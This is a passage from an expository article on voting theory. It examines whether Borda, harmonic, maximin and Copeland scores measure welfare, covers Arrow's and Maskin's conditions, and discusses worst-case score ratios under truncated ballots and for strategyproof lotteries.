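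The argument concerns three selfish people with equal claims to a cake. In every available division, the first person gets less than a third and the other two share the rest equally. These two always want the first person to get less, and the Borda scores rank the divisions in the same order as they do. The table shows four such divisions. Its last column gives total welfare if each person's utility is the square root of their share, so that extra cake matters less to someone who already has plenty.

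| First person's share | Share of each of the others | Borda score | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 6 | 1.41 |
| 10% | 45% | 5 | 1.66 |
| 20% | 40% | 4 | 1.71 |
| 30% | 35% | 3 | 1.73 |

Borda ranks the divisions in exactly the wrong order. If utility were proportional to cake, all four would have the same total welfare, yet the Borda ratio between the top and bottom rows would still be 2. Harmonic, maximin and Copeland do no better at picking a winner, since all three elect the division that gives the first person nothing.

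D'Aspremont and Gevers call Borda a "nonstarter in the social evaluation competition", though they accept that it may be a decent method for political decisions. They see no contradiction in approving of a voting procedure while objecting morally to a law it produces. Their chapter therefore supports Borda as a possible voting method but is a poor source for the claim that Borda scores measure welfare.

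### A third candidate reverses the order

The cake example depends on what people get from each option, but another objection can be made from the ballots alone. Suppose three voters prefer x to y and two prefer y to x. Borda gives x 3 points and y 2. Then a third option, z, is added. The three voters rank x, y, z, and the two rank y, z, x. Borda now gives x 6 points and y 7, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

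A candidate's welfare should not depend on who else is running, at least if voters' utilities aren't rescaled whenever the list changes, but all four scores do. When a new candidate is added, the existing candidates' Borda and Copeland scores rise or stay the same, while their harmonic and maximin scores fall or stay the same.

Harmonic, maximin and Copeland still put x ahead of y in this example, but adding different candidates can change that. The table gives x's score first and y's second. In every row, three voters prefer x to y and two prefer y to x.

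| Ballots | Borda | Harmonic | Maximin | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: x, y; 2: y, x | 3, 2 | 4, 3.5 | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| 3: x, y, z; 2: y, z, x | 6, 7 | 3.67, 3.5 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 2: x, y, z; 1: z, x, y; 2: y, z, x | 5, 6 | 3.17, 3.33 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| 1: x, y, z, w; 2: z, w, x, y; 2: y, z, w, x | 5, 8 | 2.17, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

When one of x's supporters ranks z first instead of last, the harmonic rule switches from x to y, while maximin and Copeland tie x and y. With a fourth candidate, w, all four scores put y ahead of x.

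Maximin and Copeland are partly protected from the effects of adding candidates. If x beats every existing rival and every new candidate by majority, x remains the Condorcet winner, so both rules still elect x. The harmonic rule lacks this protection, since every positional rule sometimes fails to elect a Condorcet winner.

Arrow ruled out such reversals with a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires society's ranking of x and y to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. The condition applies to a fixed list of candidates, so a candidate who isn't running counts as one everybody ranks last. The original two-candidate election then becomes three ballots of x, y, z and two of y, x, z, and Borda puts x ahead 8 to 7. If the last two voters move z above x, then y leads 7 to 6.

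One reason for the condition is to prevent spoilers. Maskin gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries in the United States:

- 40% of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, Rubio.
- 35% rank Kasich first, then Trump, Rubio.
- 25% rank Rubio first, then Kasich, Trump.

Plurality elects Trump, even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters had ranked Rubio last, Kasich would have won with 60% of first places. Independence forbids this kind of change in the winner.

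Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives while also producing a consistent ranking for every profile, respecting unanimous preferences and avoiding a dictator. Scores always produce a consistent ranking, so a scoring method that respects unanimity and has no dictator must violate independence, however it assigns points.

### Scoring over every conceivable option

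Sen described a way to stop new candidates from changing the scores. The Borda count usually covers only the options on offer, but it could cover all conceivable options. D'Aspremont and Gevers also allow the set of alternatives in their framework to be either the available options or all conceivable ones.

If z is always on the list, x always scores 6 and y scores 7. Their order then doesn't reverse when z joins the race, but only because y now wins when x and y are the only candidates, even though three of the five voters prefer x.

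Someone must also decide what counts as a separate option. Suppose ten nearly identical versions of z replace it on the list, and each voter ranks them together where z was. Candidate x then scores 33 and y scores 52, so the ratio of y's score to x's rises from 1.17 to 1.58. One could count the ten versions as a single option, but this requires a judgement about which differences matter, which the ballots don't contain.

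The longer list does change the result for the cake. If the cake is cut into 20 slices, there are 231 ways to divide them among three people. A division gets one point from each person for every alternative that would give that person fewer slices. The four divisions in the earlier table now score 330, 347, 358 and 363, from the most unequal to the least, which is the same order as total welfare under square-root utilities.

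However, the agreement comes from counting divisions, not from anything about the people. There are 21 ways to give someone no slices and only one way to give them all 20, so each extra slice moves a division past fewer alternatives in that person's ranking and adds fewer points than the one before. This would happen even if the person enjoyed every slice equally, so the score still doesn't measure welfare, even though a fixed list of alternatives makes it stable.

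Measured utilities can also depend on which options are listed. D'Aspremont and Gevers think that relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and then adds them, handles the cake example better than Borda does. With square-root utilities and only the four divisions listed, it still ranks the most unequal division first, with a total of 2, while the least unequal gets 1. If the scale instead runs from no cake to the whole cake, the least unequal division ranks above the most unequal. Arrow similarly criticised relative utilitarianism because adding an option that everyone considers worst can change which option comes first.

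### Intervening candidates as evidence

Maskin defends Borda's sensitivity to z. He argues that a voter's ranking z between y and x is evidence of a stronger preference for y over x, and that Arrow's condition is too strict because it prevents society from using this evidence.

His proof assumes that an observer has no reason to expect any candidate to be better liked than another. For any three utility levels, high, middle and low, every assignment of x, y and z to those levels is then equally likely. The gap between x and y is the whole distance from high to low if z is between them, but only one of the two smaller steps if z is above or below both. The expected gap is therefore larger when z is in between.

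With three candidates, if z isn't between x and y, it is equally likely to be above or below them. The expected gap between x and y is then the average of the upper and lower steps, which is half the distance between the highest and lowest utilities. Borda is therefore right, on average, to give two points instead of one for a gap with one candidate in between, whatever the distribution of utilities. With four or more candidates, the corresponding proportions depend on the distribution.

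But a ballot also shows where z ranks, which is evidence about welfare for an observer who knows the distribution of utilities. In the main example, the three supporters of x all put z last. If utilities are exponential, as in an earlier average-case example, the expected gap is 1 between first and second place and 1.5 between first and third. Candidates x and y then have equal expected welfare, because 3 × 1 equals 2 × 1.5. With uniform utilities, y is ahead by 3.0 to 2.75. How much evidence z's position provides therefore depends on what we assume about voters.

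Maskin replaces Arrow's condition with a weaker one. Society's ranking of x and y may depend on how each voter ranks them and on how many candidates the voter places between them, but on nothing else. He proved that Borda is the only continuous method that satisfies this condition for every profile together with anonymity and neutrality, which Young's theorem also uses, and two others:

- If a candidate rises on some ballots relative to a rival, the candidate can't fall relative to that rival in the social ranking, and any tie between them breaks in the candidate's favour.
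- If separate groups of voters all produce the same strict social ranking, the candidate at the top of it also comes first when the groups vote together.

The main example shows how harmonic, maximin and Copeland fail the weaker condition. When one voter changes x, y, z to z, x, y, there are still no candidates between x and y. Borda keeps y one point ahead, but harmonic reverses the order of x and y, and maximin and Copeland replace x's lead with a tie.

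The condition on groups is necessary when there are three candidates. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed three-candidate rules that satisfy the weaker independence condition and other sensible requirements but are far from Borda. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version of Maskin's theorem for four or more candidates and a finite number of voters.

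Maskin's theorem is a strong argument for using Borda to rank candidates. It doesn't show that the scores measure amounts of welfare, because his conditions apply only to the ranking, and squared Borda scores would satisfy them equally well.

The theorem also implies comparisons between people that none of its conditions mentions. If one voter ranks x two places above y, that cancels two voters who each rank y one place above x. Maskin calls such comparisons an emergent property of the conditions. D'Aspremont and Gevers had warned that weakening independence could produce comparisons as a by-product of a voting procedure, and that the resulting ranking would probably be unsuitable for judging welfare. The cake example supports their warning, because Borda meets all of Maskin's conditions there and still favors the most unequal division.

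Current theory has refuted the claim that social choice strictly requires comparisons of welfare between people, but *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2020) argues that a broader version of the claim survives.

### Moral theories that only rank options

The philosopher William MacAskill applies the Borda rule to a different problem, choosing between options when unsure which moral theory is correct. Someone in this position could weigh how much better one option is than another under each theory. But some theories only rank the options, and others use scales that can't be compared. MacAskill proposes the Borda rule for these cases. The theories serve as voters, each weighted by the person's confidence in it. He discusses the proposal in the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, and the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) has a chapter on the analogy with voting.

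Suppose a person has 60% confidence in a theory that ranks x, y, z and 40% in one that ranks y, z, x. The weighted Borda scores are 1.2 for x and 1.4 for y, so the person should choose y. If z becomes unavailable, x wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The five-voter example has the same proportions and the same reversal.

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, objects that Borda treats these theories as if they contained amounts. If a theory only ranks x above y and y above z, it gives no reason to treat the difference between x and z as twice the difference between x and y. Tarsney also objects that the result depends on how finely we divide the options, which is the problem with the ten versions of z. He prefers to choose from the uncovered set, which depends only on pairwise victories.

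The first objection is more serious for theories that only rank options than for voters in elections. Voters may have strengths of preference that their ballots don't report, and a Borda score can be an estimate of those. A theory that only ranks options has no such strengths, so the scores can't measure how good the options are according to it. MacAskill's proposal can still be a reasonable way to decide.

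Even as a way to make decisions, the Borda rule has a problem. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that it and several alternatives can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person finds at all plausible. Suppose one choice matters slightly according to theory A and enormously according to theory B, while the reverse is true of a second choice. If the positions of other options lead Borda to follow A on the first choice and B on the second, both theories rate the result as worse than the opposite pair of choices, since Borda follows each theory only on the choice that matters less according to that theory.

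### Satisfaction defined by rank

A score can also measure welfare by definition. Darmann, Eckert and Klamler (2024), in *A Comparison of Social Welfare Functions Using the Gini Coefficient*, define a voter's satisfaction by how high the voter ranks the winner. They describe their measure as formally equivalent to Borda utilities. Total satisfaction is then the winner's Borda score, and twice the score means twice the satisfaction if a last place counts as zero satisfaction.

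They apply the Gini coefficient to this measure to study inequality between voters. The coefficient is 0 when everyone is equally satisfied and approaches 1 when one voter has all the satisfaction. On the 62 ballots, it is 0.55 if plurality elects a and 0.16 if Borda elects d. Here Borda produces more satisfaction and less inequality than plurality.

Even if we accept satisfaction by rank as the measure, the outcome with the highest total need not have the fairest distribution. In *Borda vs. Plurality Rule*, Klamler reports that Borda distributes satisfaction more equally than plurality when there are three candidates, but that plurality can do better when there are four or more. With exactly three voters, Borda does better as long as plurality has a clear winner.

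This approach gives Borda scores and their ratios a clear meaning, but it changes what welfare means. Satisfaction by rank suits an organiser who wants voters to get a candidate high on their lists, however strongly they feel. It doesn't help someone who wants to know how much good a candidate would do. When z joins the five-voter election, x's three supporters go from ranking y last of two to ranking y second of three. Their measured satisfaction with a win for y rises from zero to half the maximum, although they like y no more than before.

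## How far truncated ballots can lead each rule astray

So far every voter has ranked every candidate. Few people would do this carefully for 20 candidates, and Bentert and Skowron cite a common belief that people can rank at most five to nine. An organiser may therefore ask voters to rank only their k favourites. A rule applied to these truncated ballots may elect a different candidate than it would on full ballots.

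Ayadi and colleagues measured how often a rule selects the true winner from truncated ballots. They also measured the ratio between the full-ballot scores of the true winner and the candidate selected from truncated ballots.

### Rules for incomplete rankings

A positional rule must assign points to the candidates a voter leaves out. Ayadi and colleagues consider giving each of them either zero or the average of the points for the missing places. With 20 candidates and k = 5, the missing Borda places are worth 14 points down to 0, so the average is 7.

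Under maximin and Copeland, a voter who lists only one of two candidates counts as preferring that one. A voter who lists neither counts as supporting neither in the contest between them.

In the opening example with 62 ballots, asking voters for one name elects a, but asking for two is enough to elect d under Borda, harmonic, maximin and Copeland. If unlisted candidates get zero points, d has 121 truncated Borda points, c has 99 and a has 60. Candidate d also beats every rival in the truncated head-to-head counts, where its smallest tally is 32.

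Ayadi and colleagues proved that Young's theorem carries over to truncated ballots. Any rule for top-k ballots can also be used on full ballots by ignoring everything below place k. If the rule meets Young's four conditions, it must be positional, and a positional rule ignores the lower places only if it gives them all the same points. An organiser who wants a rule that meets those conditions therefore has to choose the points for each listed place and a single number of points that every unlisted candidate gets.

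### The worst case for positional rules

Let s(j) be the points for place j. If unlisted candidates get zero, the score ratio is at most

1 − s(k+1)/s(1) + m·s(k+1)/(s(1) + … + s(k)).

The formula comes from comparing the truncated winner, x, with the true winner, y. The truncated ballots give out n(s(1) + … + s(k)) points among m candidates, so x has at least 1/m of them. Candidate y has no more truncated points than x, but may gain many more from the hidden places. Its gain is largest if its truncated points come from first places, because it then appears on as few truncated ballots as possible and can be in place k+1, the best hidden place, on all the others. If x gains nothing from the hidden places, dividing y's total by x's gives the formula.

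For Borda with 20 candidates and k = 5, we can build ballots that reach this limit. Out of every 76 voters, 17 rank x first and 59 rank x last. A different 17 rank y first, and the other 59 rank y sixth. The remaining 18 candidates fill the other top-five places so that their truncated scores are equal.

All 20 candidates then have 323 truncated points for every 76 voters, and a tie-break elects x. On the full ballots x, whom more than three-quarters of voters rank last, still has 323 points, but y has 323 + 59 × 14 = 1,149. The ratio of y's score to x's is 3.56, exactly the value of the formula.

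If unlisted candidates get the average of 7 points instead of zero, the same kind of profile gives a ratio of 3.80. The worst case is slightly worse, even though the average seems like a fairer guess about where voters would rank those candidates.

For harmonic points the formula gives a limit of 2.29, which is valid but which no ballots reach. The argument that the limit is exact requires last place to be worth nothing, but a harmonic last place among 20 candidates is worth 1/20 of a point, so the truncated winner always gains a little from ballots that don't list it. With this gain included, the worst possible ratio is about 1.93, which occurs when x gets all its truncated points from fifth places.

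As the number of candidates grows, the Borda limit grows in proportion to m/k and the harmonic limit in proportion to m/(k log k). For rules that give one point to each of a voter's top few candidates, the worst ratio is m/k whenever more than k places earn a point.

### The worst case for maximin and Copeland

Maximin can do much worse. Suppose 20 candidates are arranged in a circle, and each of 20 voters ranks a different candidate first, followed by the next four around the circle. Every candidate then appears once in each of the five places, so any rule can separate them only by a tie-break.

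Suppose the tie-break elects x, and let y be the candidate just before x in the circle. If every voter who doesn't list y would have put y sixth, only the voter who ranks x first prefers x to y, so x has a maximin score of 1. Only five voters list any given rival of y, and everyone else prefers y to that rival, so y scores 15. Copying the ballots extends the example to larger electorates.

Bentert and Skowron used this argument to prove that no deterministic rule that picks a single winner from truncated ballots can guarantee a maximin ratio below m−k. The poor guarantee therefore comes from the truncated ballots, not from the particular way of truncating maximin.

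Ayadi and colleagues also state an upper limit of m−k+1, which would be 16 here, but their proof has a gap. The proof assumes that filling in the hidden places can add at most m−k votes to a candidate's maximin score. This is true in the circle, where there is one ballot per candidate and each candidate is missing from m−k ballots, but with 1,000 voters the hidden places could add hundreds of votes.

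A weaker limit holds for any electorate, where the ratio is at most m. At least one candidate is first on n/m or more ballots, and those voters support that candidate against every rival even after truncation. The truncated winner scores at least as much as that candidate, so its score is at least n/m, and no candidate can score more than n.

Bentert and Skowron had already proved a better limit for the same rule, m − k + k²/(m+k−1). With 20 candidates and k = 5, this is 16.04, slightly above the 16 that Ayadi and colleagues get from m − k + 1. For k up to 4 it is below m − k + 1, so their figure is correct in those cases despite the gap. The limit is loose for long ballots. It is still 10.5 when voters list 19 of the 20 candidates, even though the last place is then obvious.

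Copeland has no limit at all, because the truncated winner can have a Copeland score of zero on the full ballots.

| Rule | Worst score ratio with 20 candidates and k = 5 |
|---|---|
| Harmonic | at most 2.29 |
| Borda | 3.56 |
| Maximin | between 15 and 16.04 |
| Copeland | unbounded |

An organiser using Borda would have to ask voters for nine names to guarantee a ratio of 2 or less, while under maximin even 17 would be too few. Ayadi and colleagues call the maximin and Copeland results very negative, though they add that these two scores make less sense as measures of welfare.

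For worst-case welfare, however, longer ballots can't improve the order of distortion under unit-sum utilities. Plurality needs only one name from each voter and already achieves the best order possible for a single-winner rule. *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* (2022) studies how low distortion can go when voters rank only their favourites.

### Electing the safest candidate

If a positional rule gives no points for last place, scoring unlisted candidates as zero achieves the best possible worst-case ratio. Ayadi and colleagues showed this by comparing their bound with one that Bentert and Skowron had proved for a more complicated method.

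That method works out the lowest and highest full score each candidate could have, given the truncated ballots. It then elects the candidate with the best guarantee, found by dividing the highest score any rival could have by the candidate's own lowest score. Bentert and Skowron give an example with six candidates and five voters, who each list three names:

- Two voters list b, e, a.
- One voter lists b, d, a.
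- One voter lists c, e, a.
- One voter lists d, a, c.

Every voter lists a, so a's Borda score is 16. Candidate b's score is between 15 and 19, because two voters don't list b and each could rank b as high as fourth, for 2 points. Giving unlisted candidates zero points elects a, by 16 to 15. The ratio could then be as high as 19/16, or about 1.19, whereas electing b would give a ratio of at most 16/15, or about 1.07. The more complicated method elects b, so it can do better on particular ballots, even though both methods have the same worst case over all ballots.

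Minimising the worst ratio can also elect a candidate who would be certain to lose on full ballots. Suppose a positional rule gives 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0 points, and four voters list two names each: b, a; c, a; d, a; and e, a. Candidate a has exactly 4 points. Each of the others has 3 and could have up to 6. Electing a keeps the ratio to at most 1.5, while electing any of the others risks a ratio of 2. But the hidden places contain 8 more points for the other four candidates, so at least two of them would finish with 5 or more, however the voters filled in those places.

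### Asking about random candidates

Bentert and Skowron also consider having each voter rank a small random set of candidates instead of their favourites. Even sets of two are enough to estimate Borda scores. A candidate earns one Borda point from a voter for each rival the voter ranks below it, so its score from that voter, divided by m−1, is the probability that the voter prefers it to a random rival. The share of comparisons a candidate wins is therefore an unbiased estimate of its Borda score, up to scale.

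Asking voters to compare random pairs of candidates works well on the ballots where truncated Borda went wrong. On average, y would win 80% of its comparisons, x would win 22%, and the other candidates would win about half. If 1,000 voters each compared one random pair, each candidate would be in about 100 comparisons, and the standard error of its share of wins would be at most about five percentage points. Candidate y would almost certainly come first, and each voter would have answered one question instead of naming five favourites.

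The method can't recover every rule. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, found exactly which positional rules an organiser can compute from rankings of t candidates at a time. In effect, the points for place j must follow a polynomial in j of degree less than t. Borda's points fall in equal steps, so they follow a polynomial of degree 1 and rankings of pairs are enough. Plurality requires rankings of all m candidates, even if the organiser learns exactly how the electorate ranks every smaller set.

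If one of two voters ranks three candidates a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a, every pair of candidates ties. Every pair also ties if the voters rank them b, a, c and c, a, b. But a has one first place in the first case and none in the second, so pairwise results cannot determine a's plurality score. Halpern and colleagues extended this idea to any number of candidates, m. They proved that when voters rank fewer than m candidates at a time, no method can guarantee a better chance of finding the plurality winner than the 1/m chance of a random guess.

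Harmonic points also fail the condition, since no polynomial of degree below m−1 passes through all of them, but they can be approximated. For 50 candidates, Bentert and Skowron found points that differ from the harmonic ones by at most 0.15 of the score for a first place if each voter ranks five random candidates, 0.03 if each ranks ten, and 0.0003 if each ranks 20.

Truncated ballots and random subsets therefore suit different rules. Plurality can be computed from each voter's first choice but not from random subsets. For Borda, random pairs are enough, while a winner chosen from top-five lists can have a Borda score far below the best candidate's.

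The head-to-head counts for maximin can also be estimated from random subsets, but this takes more data because each count covers only one pair. If 1,000 voters each compare one random pair out of 20 candidates, each of the 190 pairs gets only about five comparisons. If they each rank five random candidates instead, each pair gets about 53.

Bentert and Skowron compared truncated ballots with ballots in which each voter ranks a random subset of the candidates, using simulated elections with 50 candidates and up to 1,000 voters. For Borda, random subsets gave much better score ratios when voters and candidates were placed on a line, or when there were three groups of like-minded voters. Truncated ballots did better when preferences had little or no structure. For maximin, truncated ballots usually did better, but they did much worse when voters were on a line.

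Truncated ballots work poorly on the line because voters list only the candidates nearest to them. A central candidate may then appear on no more lists than anyone else. The voters at each end prefer the centre to the opposite end, but their ballots omit that preference.

### How often truncation finds the true winner

Worst cases require carefully arranged ballots, so Ayadi and colleagues also tested more ordinary ones. They generated elections from the Mallows model, in which voters' rankings vary around a shared reference ranking. Each pair of candidates that a ranking orders differently from the reference multiplies that ranking's probability by a number φ. When φ is small, most voters nearly agree, and when it is 1, all rankings are equally likely.

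The table shows how often the truncated rules found the true winner among seven candidates, in sets of 1,000 simulated elections with 500 voters each. The first figure in each cell is for ballots on which each voter names one candidate, and the second is for ballots that name two. A random guess would be right 14% of the time.

| Rule | φ = 0.8 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 97%, 99.6% | 86%, 95% | 74%, 86% |
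| Borda | 96%, 99% | 77%, 87% | 40%, 58% |
| Maximin | 96%, 98% | 75%, 87% | 39%, 53% |
| Copeland | 95%, 98% | 73%, 84% | 32%, 43% |

At φ = 0.7, ballots listing only one candidate were enough to find the winner in every election of this size. These Borda results gave unlisted candidates average points, but Ayadi and colleagues report that giving them zero points produced very similar results.

The success rates are high partly because of how the model works. Whenever φ is below 1, the candidate at the top of the reference ranking is likely to win under every rule in the table, and becomes almost certain to win as the electorate grows. Plurality then elects the same candidate. Success rates near 100% therefore show that the rules agree when there is a clear favourite, not that one or two names reveal most of what is on a ballot. When φ is 1, there is no favourite, and adding voters doesn't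 raise the success rate. With one name per voter, Borda's success rate was 43% with 100 voters and 40% with 500.

Ballots need to list more names when there are more candidates. With 20 candidates, 2,000 voters and φ = 0.9, six names were enough for the harmonic rule and eight for the others. With φ = 1, some simulated elections had the wrong Borda winner unless the ballots were complete.

Ayadi and colleagues tested real preferences using ballots from the 2002 election in the Irish constituency of Dublin North, which had 12 candidates and 3,662 voters. They drew random samples of voters and compared the winner on each sample's full ballots with the winner on its truncated ones. With 50 voters and three names per ballot, the harmonic rule picked the full-ballot winner in 92% of samples, compared with about 75% for Borda, maximin and Copeland. All the rules reached 100% with large enough samples.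 These results are encouraging, but every sample comes from the same election, so they all reflect whatever lead its strongest candidate had.

### Average score ratios

The average score ratios were also far better than the theorems guarantee. In simulated elections with seven candidates and 15 voters, 10,000 for each setting, harmonic had the lowest ratios, followed by Borda and then maximin. The worst possible ratio with seven candidates, when each voter names two, is 2.88 for Borda and at least 5 for maximin. Samples of 15 and 100 Dublin voters gave good ratios too.

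A low average ratio is weaker evidence than a high success rate because a random choice might achieve almost as low a ratio, as with the joke ratings. Suppose 500 voters rank seven candidates completely at random. Each candidate's Borda score is 1,500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 45, and the winner typically has about 1,565. A candidate drawn by lot would have a ratio of only about 1.04. Bentert and Skowron similarly note that when two candidates are about equally good, their own method picks either with almost the same probability. The score ratio is then close to 1 whether or not the true winner is elected.

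### Why the harmonic rule does best

Ayadi and colleagues attribute the harmonic rule's success to its closeness to plurality. Truncation can change less when the hidden places carry fewer points. With 20 candidates, the top five places hold 63% of a ballot's harmonic points but only 45% of its Borda points. Moving a candidate from sixth place to last lowers its score by 12% of the points for first place under the harmonic rule, and by 74% under Borda.

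This makes the harmonic rule easier to approximate, but not a better measure of welfare. Plurality is even easier to approximate, since voters' first choices are enough to compute it exactly, but it leaves out the rest of their rankings. If second and third places matter for welfare as much as Borda's points imply, a rule that gives them less weight loses less from truncation because its full scores already leave out some of the relevant information.

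### Asking for more names only when needed

An organiser who can return to the voters can avoid any loss of score. Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, study methods that ask voters for one more name at a time and stop when the winner is certain. The score ratio is then always 1, so they judge a method by the number of questions it asks, divided by the smallest number that would have been enough for someone who already knew all the rankings.

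The simplest method asks everyone for a first choice, then everyone for a second, and so on. Under Borda, it can waste many questions. Suppose one voter ranks a second to last and b last, and the other voters split evenly between ranking a first and b second and ranking b first and a second. After two rounds, a and b are tied and far ahead, and only the remaining voter's ballot can break the tie. The method still questions everyone in each round until that voter names a.

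Shah and Yu improve on this by no longer questioning voters who have already named every candidate who could still win, so in the example only the extra voter gets more questions. They proved that a more elaborate method for Borda needs at most order √m times the minimum number of questions. No method can guarantee a factor below 3, and it is unknown whether any constant factor is possible.

For every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, including maximin and Copeland, the worst-case factor is of order m. The proof uses an electorate in which nearly half the voters rank the two leading candidates, w and c, in their last two places. Only two of those voters prefer w to c, and their votes give w the majority. An organiser who knew the rankings would question those two to the end and ask most of the others little or nothing. Without that knowledge, the organiser has to question nearly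 half the voters almost to the end of their rankings.

As with score ratios, results in practice are much better than the worst case. Shah and Yu tested their method of dropping voters on at least 7,000 real preference data sets for each rule. It typically needed about twice the minimum number of questions, with no clear increase in this factor as the number of candidates grew. The results were only slightly worse for maximin and Copeland than for Borda.

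### Voters who stop early

Ayadi and colleagues assume that the organiser sets k and that voters could have ranked more candidates. In many real elections, voters decide how many candidates to rank, and the treatment of unlisted candidates then affects how they vote. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) notes that if a first place earns full points however short the ballot is, and unlisted candidates get nothing, voters can help their favourite by listing nobody else. A common remedy gives fewer points to the first name on a shorter ballot, but it may push voters into ranking candidates insincerely so that their favourite gets full points. The study prefers to give unlisted candidates the average of the remaining points. This reason for averaging applies only when ballots vary in length, and it may outweigh the slightly worse worst-case ratio.

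Short ballots can also change how rules compare. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) simulated voters along a political spectrum and allowed them to leave candidates off their ballots. With more realistic voter behaviour, Borda sometimes elected more moderate candidates than rules that always elect a Condorcet winner.

*Proportionality in Practice* (2025), which studies committees rather than single winners, estimated the missing places in real elections by extending each short ballot in line with longer ballots that began the same way. Every possible committee met a standard test of proportional representation in 27.5% of the elections before the extension and 21.8% afterwards, so the missing places made little difference. But the method assumes that voters who stopped early would have continued like those who didn't, and it can't test that assumption.

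## Whether the ratio depends on where the score is set to zero

The worst-case ratios for truncated ballots are calculated with each rule's usual points. Borda gives 0 points for last place, but a rule that gave 1 point for last place, 2 for the place above, and so on would always elect the same candidate as Borda. On the 62 ballots, the extra point per ballot raises d's score from 131 to 193 and a's from 77 to 139, which lowers the ratio of their scores from 1.70 to 1.39.

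Adding ten points to the score for each place would lower the ratio to 1.08, and subtracting 1.2 points from each would raise it to about 22. Adding or subtracting a suitable constant can produce any ratio above 1. A Borda ratio therefore doesn't measure how much better d is than a unless something other than the voting rule determines where zero is.

### Interval and ratio scales

Temperature ratios also depend on where zero is set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two temperatures are about 333 and 303, a ratio of 1.10.

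The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens called Celsius an interval scale and Kelvin a ratio scale. We can change both the unit and the zero of an interval scale without losing information, so only comparisons of differences are meaningful. A rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale we can change only the unit, so ratios of values are meaningful too.

Multiplying all the points in a positional rule by the same positive number, or moving their zero by adding the same number to each, never changes the winner. Copeland and maximin scores can be changed in even more ways, since any change that preserves their order elects the same candidate.

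A score that counts people has a natural zero. Candidate d's maximin score is 37 voters and a's is 20, so d has 1.85 times as many supporters in its hardest contest as a has in its own. But we could equally count opponents, and the ratio would then be 1.68, because a faces 42 opponents in its hardest contest and d faces 25.

Utility theory supplies only an interval scale. The standard method, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives a person's utilities from their choices between lotteries. Suppose we give a voter's favourite a utility of 1 and their least favourite a utility of 0. If the voter finds their second choice exactly as good as a 60% chance of the favourite and a 40% chance of the least favourite, the second choice has a utility of 0.6. If we had given the favourite 200 and the least favourite 100, the second choice would have a utility of 160. The second choice is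 60% of the way from the least favourite to the favourite on both scales, but we can't tell from the voter's choices whether the favourite is twice as good as the second choice.

We can find the candidate with the highest total utility without fixing a zero. If we add 5 to one voter's utility for every candidate, every total rises by 5, and the order of the totals and the gaps between them stay the same. But the ratios between totals change, and distortion is one of those ratios. In the earlier four-voter example, Borda elected x, whose total might be 0 while each rival's was 1, so the distortion was unbounded. If every voter also got 0.1 from having any winner, x's total would be 0.4 and each rival's 1.4. The ratio would be 3.5, although the voters would still lose 1 unit by electing x.

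### Procaccia's strategyproof lotteries

In *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, Procaccia (2010) computed worst-case score ratios for several rules, and his results show how much the choice of zero can matter. He wanted to prevent strategic voting. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that elect a single winner from three or more candidates without a lottery. If every candidate can win under such a rule and no voter is a dictator, then on some profile a voter can gain by misreporting their ranking.

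Lotteries can avoid this problem. A lottery is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever their utilities are. Procaccia asked how close the expected score of the winner of a strategyproof lottery can come to the best score. He divides the expected score by the best score, so his ratio of 1/2 is a score ratio of 2.

Allan Gibbard had shown in 1977 that every strategyproof lottery is a random choice among two kinds of simple rule. In one kind, a single voter's ballot decides the winner. In the other, only two particular candidates can win. Procaccia built a lottery from each kind:

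- For a positional rule, use the lottery described earlier, which draws a voter and then a place on that voter's ballot.
- For Copeland, draw two candidates at random and elect the one whom a majority prefers, or toss a coin if they tie.

Both lotteries elect each candidate with probability proportional to the candidate's score. On the 62 ballots, the Borda version elects d 35% of the time and a 21%. The winner's expected Borda score is 105.6, which gives a score ratio of 1.24.

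The worst case depends on the best candidate's share of the points. For a given share, the expected score is lowest when the other candidates split the remaining points equally. Under plurality, the worst share is 1/√m, which gives a ratio of (√m + 1)/2. Under Borda, the best candidate's share can't exceed 2/m, because a first place is worth only twice the average place. The ratio is then at most 2 − 2/m when there are at least four candidates, and the same bound holds for Copeland.

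The table compares these worst-case ratios for 100 candidates with those of a draw that gives every candidate the same chance. Procaccia gives no useful lottery for maximin, so the maximin entry is a limit that no strategyproof lottery can beat.

| Score | Equal-chance draw | Strategyproof lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100 | 5.5 |
| Borda | 2 | 1.98 |
| Copeland | 2 | 1.98 |
| Veto | 1.01 | 1.01 |
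| Maximin | 100 | at least 16.7 |

Procaccia proved that these lotteries are close to the best possible. No strategyproof lottery has a ratio of lower order than √m for plurality, or a ratio that stays clearly below 2 for Borda or Copeland as the number of candidates grows. For maximin, the ratio is always of order m. In his proof for maximin, m−1 voters rank most of the candidates in a rotating order and each put one special candidate somewhere in the top half of their ballot. The special candidate scores at least m/2 and every other candidate scores 1, but it can't be identified from a single ballot, where it could be any of the m/2 candidates in the top half.

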